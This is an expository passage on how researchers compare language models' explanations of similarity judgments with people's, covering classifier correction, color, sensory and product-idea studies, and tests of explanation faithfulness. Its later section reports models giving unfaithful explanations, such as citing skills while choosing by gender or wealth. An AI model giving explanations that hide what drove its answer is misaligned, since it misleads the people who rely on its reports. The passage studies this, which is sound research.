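The alternative is to hand-code a random sample of the model's own explanations and use it to adjust the classifier's total. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) shows that it gives valid confidence intervals without any assumptions about the classifier.

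The classifier labeled 662 of Llama-7B's 1,200 explanations abstract. Suppose that raters code a random 200 of the 1,200 and find 90 abstract (45%), where the classifier found 110 (55%). The classifier's share is then 10 points too high. It labeled 552 of the other 1,000 explanations abstract (55.2%), so subtracting 10 points gives an estimate of 45.2% for those.

The general formula, as in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), is

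θ̂ = (λ/U) Σ g(uncoded) + (1/L) Σ (Z − λg(coded))

Here g is the classifier's label for an explanation (1 for abstract, 0 for anything else), Z is the raters' label, L is the number of hand-coded explanations and U is the number of uncoded ones. The factor λ sets the classifier's weight. When λ is 1, the formula is the calculation above. When λ is 0, it is just the average of the raters' labels. For any fixed λ, the estimate is unbiased even if the classifier is biased.

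A poor classifier improves the estimate only slightly, though it doesn't bias it. If its yes/no labels for a category correlate at 0.4 with the raters', having it label 1,000 more explanations helps about as much as hand-coding another 30. Researchers with a weak classifier might as well hand-code a few hundred explanations and report the category shares from those.

Design-based supervised learning is a related method that lets raters code some explanations more often than others. Each explanation gets a corrected label:

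corrected label = g + (R/π)(Z − g)

R is 1 if raters coded the explanation and 0 if they didn't, and π is the probability that it was chosen for coding. If the classifier labels an explanation abstract and nobody codes it, its corrected label stays at 1. If it had a one-in-five chance of being chosen and the raters decide that it isn't abstract, its corrected label is 1 + (0 − 1)/0.2 = −4. A label of −4 makes sense only in the average, where it corrects for this error and about four others that the raters didn't look at.

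This method suits rare categories, such as word associations, because researchers could have raters check every explanation the classifier puts in that category and one in ten of the rest. Baumann and colleagues note that it works however biased the labels are, provided researchers know each explanation's chance of being chosen and none has a chance near zero.

The method can work with few hand-coded texts. *Can Large Language Models Transform Computational Social Science?* (2023) reports a test on 17 tasks in which, with 25 hand-coded texts, the confidence intervals contained the true value more than 86% of the time. Those intervals can still be too wide to be useful.

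Both methods fail if the hand-coded sample isn't random. A researcher who codes only explanations that are easy to classify will conclude that the classifier is better than it is. Both methods also treat the raters' labels as the truth, which *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023) lists as a limitation. This is especially worrying here because Liu and Lupyan's raters often disagreed at first, and another pair might have settled on different labels.

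### Comparing question by question

Suppose now that every explanation is in the right category. As with the thunder and Beijing questions, the overall shares can still match when the reasons don't. In this invented example, 20 people and a model sampled 20 times explain two answers:

| | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| A sunny day is orange | 16 perceptual, 4 word association | 4 perceptual, 16 word association |
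| A demon is Las Vegas | 4 perceptual, 16 word association | 16 perceptual, 4 word association |
| Both questions together | 20 perceptual, 20 word association | 20 perceptual, 20 word association |

The distance between the totals is 0, but the distance on each question is 60 points. For the sunny day, people mostly cite the color of the sun and the model mostly cites a phrase, while the reverse is true for the demon. Yehudai and colleagues compare only totals, so their results can't rule out such differences on individual questions.

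Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, found this pattern in current models on a related task. They took an experiment in which people list the properties, situations or associations that come to mind for abstract nouns, and repeated it with 21 models and 293 nouns. They sorted the answers into four categories: sensorimotor, internal states and emotion, social, and verbal association. The models gave more verbal associations and fewer emotions than people did, but their overall shares of sensorimotor and social properties were close to people's.

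The models' category shares matched people's poorly for individual nouns. For each of the four categories, the researchers calculated the correlation across nouns between people's share and the model's, then averaged the four correlations. The best model scored about 0.37, compared with an estimated 0.97 for two groups of people. A model could therefore mention sensory experience about as often as people do overall, but for different words. Larger models did no better than smaller ones, and the models resembled one another more than they resembled people.

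Sorting errors would also lower such correlations, so Chlapanis and colleagues recoded the answers of three leading models by hand. This changed the average correlation by about 0.01 and the category shares by about 2 points. Using a language model to sort the answers therefore doesn't explain the low agreement.

Researchers could make the same comparison for cross-domain questions, since Liu and Lupyan have published all their responses, coded by kind of similarity. The simplest method is to average the distance between people's and the model's category shares over the 75 questions. Small samples inflate this average. With 20 people and 16 model explanations per question, two groups with the same underlying mix of reasons could easily be 20 to 25 points apart on a typical question. The comparison therefore needs a human benchmark, such as the average distance between two random halves of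 the 20 people, adjusted for the halves' smaller size.

Counting how often the model's most common kind of reason matches people's gives a result that is easy to understand but can overstate their agreement. Abstract alignment was the most common kind in 26 of Liu and Lupyan's 32 domain pairings, so a model that always gave an abstract reason would match people on 81% of them, even if it ignored the domains it was comparing. Correlations like those of Chlapanis and colleagues avoid this problem because a model that always gives the same kind of reason has no variation to correlate with people's. They can show, for example, whether the model gives more perceptual reasons on the questions where people do.

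### Explaining random pairs

Even if a model's category shares matched people's on every question, the questions themselves could explain the match. The researchers gave the models people's answers to explain, and some pairs make one reason obvious. For example, almost anyone asked why thunder would be a drum will mention sound. To find out how much the shares depend on the pair, we can ask models to explain pairs that nobody chose. Yehudai and colleagues don't report such a control.

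The researcher can easily make the pairs by shuffling the answers within each target domain, so that thunder gets the flute that someone chose for a cat, and the cat gets the drum. This changes the pairing but not how often each answer appears. The model then explains the shuffled pairs with the same prompt, and the same classifier sorts the explanations.

If the model's shares barely change, they mostly reflect how it writes explanations regardless of the pair, and a match with people's shares would be close to a coincidence. If perceptual reasons become much rarer, because a flute doesn't sound like thunder, the explanations depend on the pair. This would show that the model recognizes when two things sound alike, but not that it would use the sound to choose an answer.

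Abstract alignment will probably be the hardest category to interpret, because a writer who is willing to stretch can describe any two things as powerful, gentle or mysterious. Since about half of the models' explanations are abstract, it would be useful to know whether the proportion is any lower for good pairs than for random ones.

Some random pairs will be good matches by chance. The 417 pairs from Liu and Lupyan's third experiment are a more controlled set, and people have already rated them. It should be easier for a model to explain why a dove would be wind chimes (the closest match) than why it would be an organ (the most distant). If the model gives equally confident abstract reasons for both, those reasons don't reflect the similarity that people perceive.

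People should explain the random pairs too, because they may respond to odd pairs differently from models. In a study of creativity, Liu and colleagues scored 1,400 ideas that people and models had produced by drawing on another domain. People tended to carry over surface features, such as how something looks, while models carried over structures and functions. Comparing category shares on random pairs might show a difference that doesn't appear with sensible pairs.

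### Comparing the wording

Two explanations in the same category can still make different points. One person may say that a drum is like thunder because it rumbles, and another because it is loud. Yehudai and colleagues therefore also used BERTScore to measure how similar the texts themselves were.

*BERTScore* (2019) introduced the measure as an alternative to counting exact matches between words or phrases. A language model converts each token of the two texts into a list of numbers that depends on the token's context. The program then pairs each token with the most similar token in the other text and averages the similarities, so "loud" and "noisy" can count as a near match.

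For each pair of sources, the researchers drew one explanation per statement from each source and averaged the 75 scores. The reported averages, 85.7% between models and 83.6% between models and people, differ significantly, but they aren't quite consistent with the scores for individual pairs. The six comparisons between models range from 86.0 to 88.6 and average 87.4, so the gap between the two averages is closer to 4 points than to 2.

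The researchers warn that their score of 83.6% is useful only for comparisons, so it doesn't by itself show strong agreement. According to the release notes for the BERTScore software, which PyUp reproduces, good and bad examples get very similar scores when the program uses RoBERTa models. In the Hugging Face forum thread *Why this BERTScore has a high precision?*, a user got 0.86 when comparing "who are you" with "look at the dogs".

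The software can rescale scores to fix this. In the example on the package page for *bert-score 0.3.13*, a raw score of 0.959 becomes 0.759, which implies that the program treats a raw score of about 0.83 as zero. If Yehudai and colleagues used the same settings, which they don't state, the models' score with people would fall from 83.6% to about 3%, and their score with one another from 87.4% to about 25%. On that scale, the models' explanations have a moderate amount in common with one another and almost nothing with people's.

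The low score doesn't show that models and people give different reasons. People's notes are so short that they might score just as low against one another, and the researchers don't report that comparison. For example, "Red sox" and "their baseball team" name the same link but would probably get a low score.

Yehudai and colleagues also found that perceptual explanations were more alike (87.7%) than those that cited a common mediator (84.7%) or an abstract quality (85.0%). They suggest that models and people rely on the same perceptual attributes. The explanations could also be more alike because there are fewer ways to describe a color or a sound. Anyone who explains why a sunny day is orange is likely to use the words "sun" and "color", whereas people could cite any of dozens of shared abstract qualities.

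Researchers could use shuffling here as well, scoring each model explanation against a person's reason for the same pair and against a person's reason for a different pair in the same category. If the first score is clearly higher, the model's explanation and the person's reason share something specific to that pair. If the scores are about equal, the overlap comes from the category's vocabulary and the general style of explanations.

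## Repeating the comparison on other tasks

Yehudai and colleagues compared the reasons that models and people gave on a single set of 75 statements. Three other teams compared people and models on related tasks, and only one found close agreement. Ethan Nadler, Douglas Guilbeault and colleagues (2025) asked people and models which color goes with a word. Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, had models rate how similar two sounds, colors or tastes are. Liu and colleagues asked people and models for product ideas inspired by unrelated things, such as a car inspired by a pickle.

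### Color metaphors

Nadler and colleagues recruited more than 500 men with normal color vision and more than 150 colorblind men. According to Stanford's *Does AI interpret colors like we do?* (2025), they recruited only men, who are more often colorblind, to avoid possible differences in color perception between men and women. Participants chose which of 12 colors fitted a word best and which fitted it least. The researchers also asked GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model trained on text, every question more than 100 times.

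Most of the words, unlike "grass" and "blood", had no obvious color. They included emotions such as shame, subjects such as math, the numbers one to five, and made-up words such as "smeex". In AIhub's interview *Statistical or embodied?* (2026), Guilbeault says the team expected a system that learns from text to do well on emotions, since writers often connect anger with red. Made-up words give it much less information, although some contain hints. "Glicker", for example, resembles "glint", "gleam" and "glimmer", which all relate to light.

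For any given word, about 20–40% of people chose the same color, compared with 8% if everyone had picked at random. A single favorite color can't explain this agreement, because the most common choice was blue for "math" and gray for "gricker". Some people may still favor one color whatever the word, as Liu and Lupyan's participants favored dogs.

GPT-3.5 was consistent too. It linked "math" with blue more strongly than people did, but it overwhelmingly chose green for "gricker". This consistency means less than consistency among people, because all the answers came from one model.

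The researchers included colorblind men to test whether people learn color associations mainly from language. If they do, colorblind men should rely on language at least as much as other men, and their choices should resemble the model's. But the two groups of men shared more associations with each other than with GPT-3.5. Guilbeault concludes that colorblind people also draw on emotions, sounds and whatever colors or shades of gray they see. That may be right, but the two groups probably also shared much of their culture and understood the survey in the same way. The result is good evidence that GPT-3.5's choices differ from people's, but weaker evidence that bodily experience is the reason.

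The model also had trouble with opposites. People most often chose pink as the opposite of "math", while GPT-3.5 most often chose purple. There is no correct answer, but purple is an odd choice because the model had matched "math" with blue, a neighboring color.

In another part of the study, the researchers asked for explanations and added a group of professional painters. People gave embodied reasons, which draw on bodily or sensory experience of color, more often than the model did, and painters gave them most often. According to McNulty (2025), in *Can ChatGPT actually “see” red?*, the model often cited emotional and cultural associations instead. When asked about the sentence "it was a very pink party", it wrote that pink "is often associated with happiness, love, and kindness" and concluded that the party must have been full of good feeling.

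Under Liu and Lupyan's codebook, that explanation suggests a common mediator, because happiness is a third thing that links pink to the party. A rater could also argue for abstract alignment because both are pleasant, but it is certainly not perceptual similarity. Every model in Yehudai and colleagues' data also cited common mediators more often than people did and perceptual similarity less often. The two studies reached different conclusions, but they found differences between models and people in the same direction. It is harder to say whether the differences are similar in size, because McNulty and Stanford rank the groups without giving percentages.

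GPT-3.5 did worse on unfamiliar metaphors, such as "the meeting made him burgundy", than on familiar ones such as "they were on red alert". *Color Metaphors, Language Models, and Embodied Minds*, the researchers' summary for the Cognitive Science Society, reports that the model's responses often broke down when it had to explain its reasoning, interpret a new metaphor or reverse its own associations. The unfamiliar metaphors are a useful addition to the cross-domain test because many of the answers that Yehudai and colleagues supplied were ones that people find natural, and writers have probably described the links behind them many times. To interpret "the meeting made him burgundy", the model has to work out a link that it is unlikely to have read.

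### Ratings of sounds, colors and tastes

Marjieh and colleagues mainly wanted to know how much a model can learn about the senses from text, so they compared the model's ratings with people's and used its explanations as a supplementary check.

They gave GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 pairs of stimuli described in writing, such as two colors in the hex codes that web designers use. The prompt explained the task and gave three pairs with people's actual ratings as examples. Each model then rated every other pair from 0 (completely dissimilar) to 1 (completely similar), ten times over, and the researchers averaged the ratings. They compared the averages with people's judgments, which came from published experiments for four of the senses and from new experiments for pitch and consonants. The models can't have memorized the new data. These are the strongest correlations that the researchers highlight:

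| What the pairs differed in | Correlation with people | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 0.92 | GPT-4 |
| Loudness | 0.89 | GPT-3.5 |
| Color | 0.84 | GPT-4 |
| Consonants | 0.57 | GPT-4 |
| Taste | 0.54 | GPT-3.5 |
| Timbre (the sound quality of an instrument) | 0.42 | GPT-3.5 |

The 0.57 for consonants is better than it looks, because when the researchers split their participants into two groups, the groups' ratings of consonants correlated at only 0.63, against 0.95 for pitch. The low figure for timbre matters for questions like the one about thunder, which depend on knowing what instruments sound like. A model can write that thunder sounds like a drum without having a good sense of how a trombone's sound differs from a bassoon's.

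The researchers then used multidimensional scaling to map the ratings, placing items rated as more similar closer together. GPT-4's color ratings produced the familiar color wheel, and its consonant ratings grouped sounds by where in the mouth a speaker makes them. GPT-3's pitch ratings produced a spiral that completed a turn every 12 semitones, or one octave. Notes an octave apart differ by a doubling of frequency, and Western listeners hear them as especially similar.

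Finally, Marjieh and colleagues asked GPT-4 to explain its ratings. Their 2023 preprint presented the explanations through a few examples and word clouds, and the published version added counts. "Articulation" appeared in 78% of the explanations for consonants and "fricative" in 51%, while "brightness" appeared in 36% of those for colors and "hue" in 35%. GPT-4 cited the octave for 10 of the 13 pairs of notes that were an octave apart.

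The researchers compared the model's reasons with a pattern in models' ratings. Unlike in the comparison of category shares, they didn't sort the explanations into kinds of similarity, and they had no human reasons to compare them with. If the ratings jump at the octave and the explanations mention octaves for the same pairs, the reasons are at least consistent with the judgments. Category shares can't provide this check because they don't show whether a reason fits the answer it goes with.

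GPT-4 probably didn't mention octaves for every pair, which would have made the octave result weak evidence. The 25 notes form 300 pairs, so ten explanations are about 3% of the total. "Octave" isn't on the researchers' list of common terms for pitch, which goes down to "exact" at 4%. The explanations therefore seem to depend on the pair, and we would want to see the same in the cross-domain task.

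The color explanations are harder to interpret because the model could reach similar ratings in several ways. When the researchers replaced the hex codes with color names such as "azure" and "amber", GPT-4's ratings still correlated with people's at 0.79. With pictures of the colors, the correlation was 0.77. When they gave GPT-4 only the words that came to mind when 17 people tagged the colors, the correlation fell to 0.53 but was still significant. In all of these cases, a reason that mentions hue would sound equally sensible and a rater would mark it as perceptual similarity, so we can't tell from it whether the model used something like a color space, the names of colors or the words that people associate with them.

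People would also be unlikely to explain their similarity ratings for consonants the way GPT-4 does. Someone who rates the sounds of "s" and "f" as similar might say that both hiss, while GPT-4 would call them voiceless fricatives, though their ratings could be the same. Whether the reasons match depends on how broad the categories are. A "perceptual" category would cover both answers, but a category for technical terms would separate them.

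### Product ideas

Liu and colleagues studied whether random sources of inspiration make ideas more original, but their data also show which properties people and models take from one thing and apply to another. They divided 140 people between two conditions. In one, each participant received ten products, such as a backpack or a car, each with a randomly chosen source, such as a cactus or a symphony orchestra. Participants described a property of the source and then invented a product feature based on it. (In the other condition, people started from a user need and saw no source.) Seven people and seven models, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, completed each of 100 product–source pairs, which gave 700 ideas from people and 700 from models.

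The first author then scored all 1,400 ideas from 1 to 5. A score of 1 meant pure surface transfer, where the product takes on the look or physical feel of the source but not its function. A score of 5 meant pure structural transfer, where the product takes on a mechanism or organizing principle and doesn't resemble the source at all.

People's ideas clustered near 1 and the models' ideas near 5. For a car inspired by a pickle, many people proposed bumpy green paint, while a model proposed tiny capsules of brine that seal scratches and prevent rust. For a backpack inspired by a cactus, people suggested thorns to deter thieves, and a model suggested fine spines that collect drinking water from the air.

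The main weakness of this result is that one person, who had also helped design the study, did all the scoring. A second rater who didn't know the source of each idea would make it more convincing. Other evidence suggests that the scores capture something real. A separate group of online judges rated how useful each idea was on a five-point scale. Liu and colleagues found that these ratings rose with each step toward structural transfer, by about 0.21 points for people's ideas and by 0.06 for models' ideas. As expected, people's ideas also used more sensory and physical words, though the gap was tiny (an average rating of 3.11 against 3.07).

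Unlike the other studies, this one doesn't depend on people or models reporting their reasons accurately. A car with green, bumpy paint takes its color and texture from the pickle, however its inventor explains the idea. But we see only the ideas that people and models settled on, and Liu and colleagues point out that either could have considered other properties and rejected them.

The researchers discuss several explanations for the difference. One is effort, since people may have written down whatever came to mind while models tried to give a good response. To test this, they told several models to respond like a lazy human who doesn't think too much. The models' ideas became shorter but remained mostly structural. When told to respond as an artist who pays attention to how things look and feel, the models transferred more surface features, suggesting cars with pickle-green paint, for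 example. The researchers conclude that the gap may have less to do with effort than with which features people and models pay attention to.

They call this check preliminary and describe the results without figures. It also tests only half of the explanation. A model told to be lazy is imitating a lazy person, and may write less without changing how it finds an idea. Getting people to try harder, for example by paying them for useful ideas, would be more informative. If their ideas then became more structural, effort would explain at least part of the gap.

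Expertise is another possible explanation. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment in which people completed the sentence "a floating balloon is like…" and gave a reason. Novices named other things in the air, such as kites, whereas geoscientists named things that rise for the same reason, such as warm water in a cold sea. A model may answer more like an expert because it has read about pickles, beehives and hospitals, and few people know how all of them work.

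The researchers also suggest that people think of a pickle's color and texture first because they have seen, held and tasted pickles, whereas models learn about pickles mainly from text that explains how people make and preserve them. In support, they cite studies in which adults blind from birth listed fewer perceptual features of objects than sighted adults did, and more facts about how the objects are used.

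The expertise and experience explanations lead to different predictions. If expertise matters most, a botanist should transfer structure from a cactus but not from a symphony orchestra. If sensory experience matters most, the botanist should still think of thorns, and people should transfer fewer surface features from things they have only read about. Nobody has tested either prediction with this task.

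### Why the results differ

The table below puts the three studies beside Yehudai and colleagues' and shows who drew more on how things look, sound or feel.

| Study | Model | What the researchers classified | Who drew more on the senses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yehudai and colleagues | Llama-2 and Mistral-7B | Reasons for answers that people gave | People, slightly |
| Nadler and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | Reasons for color choices and metaphors | People, especially painters |
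| Marjieh and colleagues | GPT-4 | Nothing (they counted words in the reasons) | No human reasons to compare |
| Liu and colleagues | Seven models, including o3 | The ideas themselves | People, by a wide margin |

People drew on the senses more than models did in all three studies that allow a comparison. Chlapanis and colleagues found that models mentioned sensory properties of abstract nouns about as often as people did overall, so this isn't a general rule. But the pattern suggests that the small difference in Yehudai and colleagues' results is larger on other tasks.

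The task probably accounts for much of the variation. A product has to do something, so copying a mechanism is a sensible way to design one. The question about thunder doesn't call for a mechanism, so a model that prefers structural links has little chance to show that preference. The participants' behavior also changes with the task. In Liu and Lupyan's study, about half of the reasons cited an abstract quality, whereas people who designed products mostly copied surface features.

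The studies' categories also don't match. If someone says that a priest would be a harp because both are peaceful, the raters would code the reason as abstract alignment. Peacefulness isn't a physical feature or a mechanism, so it doesn't fit either end of the scale for product ideas. It could count as embodied if the person described feeling calm. We therefore can't convert one study's results into another's, and two teams could disagree about whether models resemble people only because they defined their categories differently.

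Newer models do better on some of these comparisons. In Marjieh and colleagues' study, which gave all the models the same prompts, GPT-4's correlations for color, pitch, taste and consonants were about 0.15 higher than the average of the other models, although it did not improve on them for loudness or timbre. Mukherjee, Mohapatra and colleagues (2026) found in *Large Language Models Estimate Fine‐Grained Human Color–Concept Associations* that GPT-4's ratings of how well 71 colors fit various concepts correlated strongly with people's. This doesn't necessarily show progress since GPT-3.5 chose green for "gricker", because the measures differ. Nadler and colleagues asked for a top choice, and a model could rank 71 colors for a concept much as people do and still have a different top choice.

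Newer models aren't always more like people, however. o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 are much newer than GPT-3.5, but the group of models that included them still differed sharply from people in the product study. A more capable model may be better both at predicting people's ratings and at finding mechanisms that most people wouldn't think of.

Instructions may matter as much as the choice of model. The same models that proposed brine capsules proposed green paint when told to answer as artists. If one line in a prompt can move a model from one end of the scale to the other, the scores describe its default response to a particular request rather than a fixed way of judging similarity. Yehudai and colleagues didn't vary their instructions in this way, so we don't know how much a similar line would change the shares they report.

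### Differences that could come from style

Some of these results depend heavily on how models write. When GPT-3.5 writes that pink "is often associated with" happiness, it describes what people generally think. A person might make the same connection by writing that pink makes them feel happy, which a rater would be more likely to call embodied. Developers often train chat models not to claim feelings or senses, so a model may avoid such wording even when its answer has the same basis as a person's. Style could therefore explain some or all of the gap in embodied reasons, and could also explain GPT-4's technical vocabulary for consonants.

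Style can't explain differences in the color choices, because men and GPT-3.5 picked from the same 12 colors. Choosing green instead of gray for "gricker" is a difference in the answer itself. Style can't explain differences in the similarity ratings either, because the ratings are numbers.

The product ideas lie in between. Liu and colleagues had o3 rewrite every idea as a one- or two-sentence description before the online judges rated it, which removed most differences in length and phrasing but left differences in content, such as that between brine capsules and green paint. But the results with the artist instruction suggest that the models usually assume the request calls for a practical feature that an engineer might propose. People may have assumed that the researchers wanted something fun. Models and people could know the same things about pickles and see the same similarities, yet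 offer ideas based on different ones.

A researcher could separate these possibilities by giving people and models the same instructions. One would ask for a reason in a few words, another for a full sentence in the first person, and a third for a reason based on how the two things look, sound or feel. If people and models differ by about the same amount under every instruction, style probably doesn't explain the difference. If the difference disappears when both write in the first person, the original comparison was measuring how they write.

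## Testing whether an explanation matches what drove the answer

A model's reason is faithful if it states what produced the answer. To test this, researchers change something that should affect the answer if the reason is faithful, then check whether the answer changes. Rewording the instructions can show how much of the gap between people's reasons and models' reasons comes from style, though it doesn't test faithfulness.

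*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) describes Turpin and colleagues (2023) as among the first to document unfaithful explanations by language models. Turpin and colleagues asked models ambiguous questions about two people from different social groups and added weak evidence about each person, such as what they were doing. The models sometimes chose by stereotype but cited the evidence as their reason.

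Matton and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 which of two applicants for a nursing job was more qualified, a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman. The model chose the woman in 74% of 100 trials. Its explanations mentioned age, skills and character but never gender. When the researchers swapped the genders and left everything else the same, the model chose the 54-year-old, now described as a woman, 70% of the time, and its explanations still never mentioned gender.

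### Changing the factor that the explanation names

The same check works for similarity. Suppose a model answers "drum" for thunder and writes "because both are loud". A counterfactual test changes the loudness to see whether the answer changes:

1. Ask the original question several times, each in a new conversation, and record the usual answer and reason.
2. Write a version of the question that changes the factor the reason names, such as "If distant, barely audible thunder were a musical instrument…".
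3. Write a control version with an edit that shouldn't matter, such as "If early-morning thunder were a musical instrument…".
4. Ask both versions in new conversations, so that the model can't see its earlier answer.
5. Repeat this for many questions and count how often the answer changes after each kind of edit.

The control is necessary because a model's answers can change for trivial reasons. In an invented example with 100 questions, the relevant edit changes 45 answers and the irrelevant edit changes 30. Without the control, a researcher might report that 45% of the explanations passed, even though the relevant edit changed only 15 more answers than the irrelevant one.

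Because both edits apply to the same questions, we can cross-tabulate the results:

| | Irrelevant edit changed the answer | Irrelevant edit didn't | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Relevant edit changed the answer** | 20 | 25 | 45 |
| **Relevant edit didn't** | 10 | 45 | 55 |
| **Total** | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The excess is 25 − 10 = 15 points, based on the questions where only one edit changed the answer. Its standard error is √(25 + 10 − 15²/100), or about 5.7 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 4 to 26 points. Even with 100 questions, the true effect could be close to zero or nearly twice the estimate.

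The excess doesn't measure the proportion of faithful explanations, because an edit may be too weak to change an answer that does depend on loudness. An edit can also change an answer for the wrong reason, since barely audible thunder has lost its rumble and menace too. A second control would change a feature the explanation left out, such as "thunder that cracks instead of rumbling", which is still loud. If that changes as many answers as the quiet thunder does, loudness mattered no more to the answers than the feature left out.

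### Comparing the factors a model names with those that matter

Testing only the named factor can miss what an explanation leaves out, as with gender in the nursing question. Matton and colleagues therefore test every factor in the question:

1. A second language model lists the factors in the question, such as each applicant's age and gender.
2. It rewrites the question to remove each factor or change its value.
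3. The model under test answers each version 50 times.
4. The researchers measure how much each edit shifts the answers. This is the factor's causal effect.
5. They count how often the model's explanations cite the factor as an influence.
6. They calculate the correlation between the effects and the rates of mention. A score of 1 means that the model mentions factors in proportion to their effects, and a negative score means that it tends to mention the ones that matter least.

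The measure of effect is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the share of each answer before the edit (*q*) and after it (*p*):

D = Σ *p* × ln(*p* / *q*)

The divergence is 0 when the edit doesn't change how often the model gives each answer. Suppose a model says "drum" 80% of the time for thunder, "gong" 10% and "cello" 10%. If the shares for barely audible thunder are 40%, 10% and 50%, the divergence is about 0.53. If those for early-morning thunder are 70%, 20% and 10%, it is about 0.05. Loudness would then have a much larger effect than the time of day, and faithful explanations would mention loudness much more often.

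Matton and colleagues ran the test on 30 questions about social groups, adapted from Turpin and colleagues' set, and 30 from medical licensing exams. The scores below are their estimates for each set, with 90% intervals.

| Model | Social questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

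The scores are all positive, so the explanations carry some information about what drove the answers. The intervals overlap too much to rank the models with confidence, although GPT-3.5, the oldest of the three, has the highest estimate on both sets.

In one example of a misleading explanation, Matton and colleagues described what a rich man and a low-income man each did at a bake sale, then asked GPT-4o which was "generally incompetent". GPT-4o nearly always replied that it couldn't tell, and always cited the men's tasks as a factor. But changing the tasks had almost no effect on its answers (0.03), while changing or removing the men's wealth, which it never mentioned, had a large one (0.64). With the wealth information removed, it often chose one of the men. The researchers suggest that safety training teaches models to avoid such judgments when a question mentions a social group, and that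 the explanations don't reveal this.

In a medical question about a young woman who had collapsed, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answer depended most on her mental state when she arrived (0.32), but its explanations never mentioned it. They always mentioned her vital signs, which affected the answer much less (0.07). Citing vital signs to explain a diagnosis sounds sensible, as does citing loudness to explain "drum".

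The test needs adapting for cross-domain questions. "If thunder were a musical instrument" has no details to remove, because the question doesn't mention loudness, which the model already associates with thunder. Researchers could write the details into the question, but mentioning loudness may make the model rely on it more. Open-ended answers are also a problem, because the divergence is infinite if the model answers an edited question with an instrument it never chose before. Total variation distance, used earlier for category shares, would still work.

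### Asking the model what would change its answer

Researchers can also ask the model to suggest the edits, with a question such as "What is the smallest change to the question that would have made you choose a different instrument?" If the model replies "If thunder were barely audible, I would have said cello", they ask about barely audible thunder in a new conversation and check whether the answer is cello.

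If the model answers "cello", the suggested change works, but we learn little if that change is drastic. Turning thunder into birdsong, for example, would change almost anyone's answer. To find out how much loudness matters, the researchers can ask the model about thunder that is deafening, loud, moderate, quiet and barely audible. If the answer already switches at "moderate", the suggested change was larger than necessary.

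Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, ran a precise version of this test on seven models. The models judged whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a house cost more than $1.5 million, or whether a patient had heart disease. Each question gave only two to four facts, such as age and education, so the researchers could ask about every combination and find exactly where a model's judgment changed. They then asked the model to change the facts so that its judgment would reverse, and in a separate run to make the smallest change that would do so.

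| | Asked for any change | Asked for the smallest change |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate, income questions | 97% | 36% |
| o3's success rate | 100% | About 40% |
| o3's average overshoot on house prices | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| Exact smallest change found, all models and tasks | 2.9% | 14.9% |

The overshoot is how much further the suggested change went than necessary, where 1 is the distance from one extreme of the dataset to the other. When models could suggest any change, they often chose an extreme one. When o3 was asked what would make it value a house above $1.5 million, it in 46% of cases suggested the largest possible house with the most bedrooms, bathrooms and floors. When told to find the smallest change, models usually suggested one too small to change the judgment.

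OpenAI's o3 and the two DeepSeek-R1 models, which reason at length before they answer, did no better overall than the others. These three models could tell which of several changes was smallest 98–100% of the time, compared with 58–72% for the other models, so arithmetic wasn't the obstacle. Mayne and colleagues read 30 of one DeepSeek model's reasoning records and found that it wrote about the judgments of an external model and didn't try to predict its own. Telling it to predict its own answers raised its success rate only from 21.4% to 23.3%.

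Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, got better results from ten Llama and Qwen models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each model labeled a film review as positive or negative, or judged whether one sentence followed from another. It then rewrote the text, changing as little as possible, so that its own label would reverse, and labeled the new version. In one example, "dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience" became "engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising".

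Larger models did much better. The smallest Llama model succeeded on 4% of film reviews and the largest on 89%, averaged over three prompts. For Qwen, the figures were 12% and 87%. The success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in size.

In the two studies, Llama 3.3 70B found a small change that reversed its judgment for only 15% of houses, while the closely related Llama 3.1 70B did so for 82% of film reviews with the plainest prompt. The tasks probably explain much of the difference. A model can reverse the label on a film review just by replacing words like "dull" with opposites like "enjoyable". To reverse its judgment of a house with a small change, it has to predict the point at which that judgment changes. The film review results are therefore weaker evidence of self-knowledge. If a rewrite replaces three negative phrases, we also don't know which of them affected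 the label.

Most cross-domain explanations are closer to the film reviews, because a model can infer that quiet thunder would suit a cello without having any information about how it chose the drum.

Kalyvas and colleagues also measured how often the models' edits fell on words that people had marked as evidence for the label. One prompt asked the model to list the words responsible for its label before rewriting the text. Averaged over 20 combinations of model and task, this raised the overlap with people's evidence from 40% to 46%. The success rate barely rose, from 62% to 63%, and stayed below the 65% the models achieved when they could see their earlier label. So a prompt can make a model's reasons look more like people's without making them more faithful, and a model's explanations could match people's category shares in the same way.

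### Predicting answers to related questions

If an explanation is faithful, it should help someone forecast what the model will do next. For the drum, the procedure could be:

1. Give observers the model's answer and reason: "drum, because both are loud".
2. Ask them to predict the model's answers to related questions, such as which instrument an explosion, a waterfall or a whisper would be.
3. Have other observers make the same predictions after seeing only the answer.
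4. Ask the model the related questions in new conversations and compare the two groups' accuracy.

Suppose observers predict correctly 55% of the time without the explanation and 70% with it. The explanation has then cut their errors from 45 to 30 in every 100 predictions, or by a third. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* reports gains of about this size for the best models, and Hong and Roth found that explanations helped both people and other models. These are the most favorable results for ordinary written explanations.

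However, an explanation can help observers for reasons unrelated to the model. "Because both are loud" may remind them that explosions are loud and whispers aren't. A third group should therefore see a reason that a person or a different model wrote for the same answer. If that group is right 68% of the time, only two of the 15 points are specific to the model's own reason. This applies Nisbett and Wilson's comparison with outside observers to a model.

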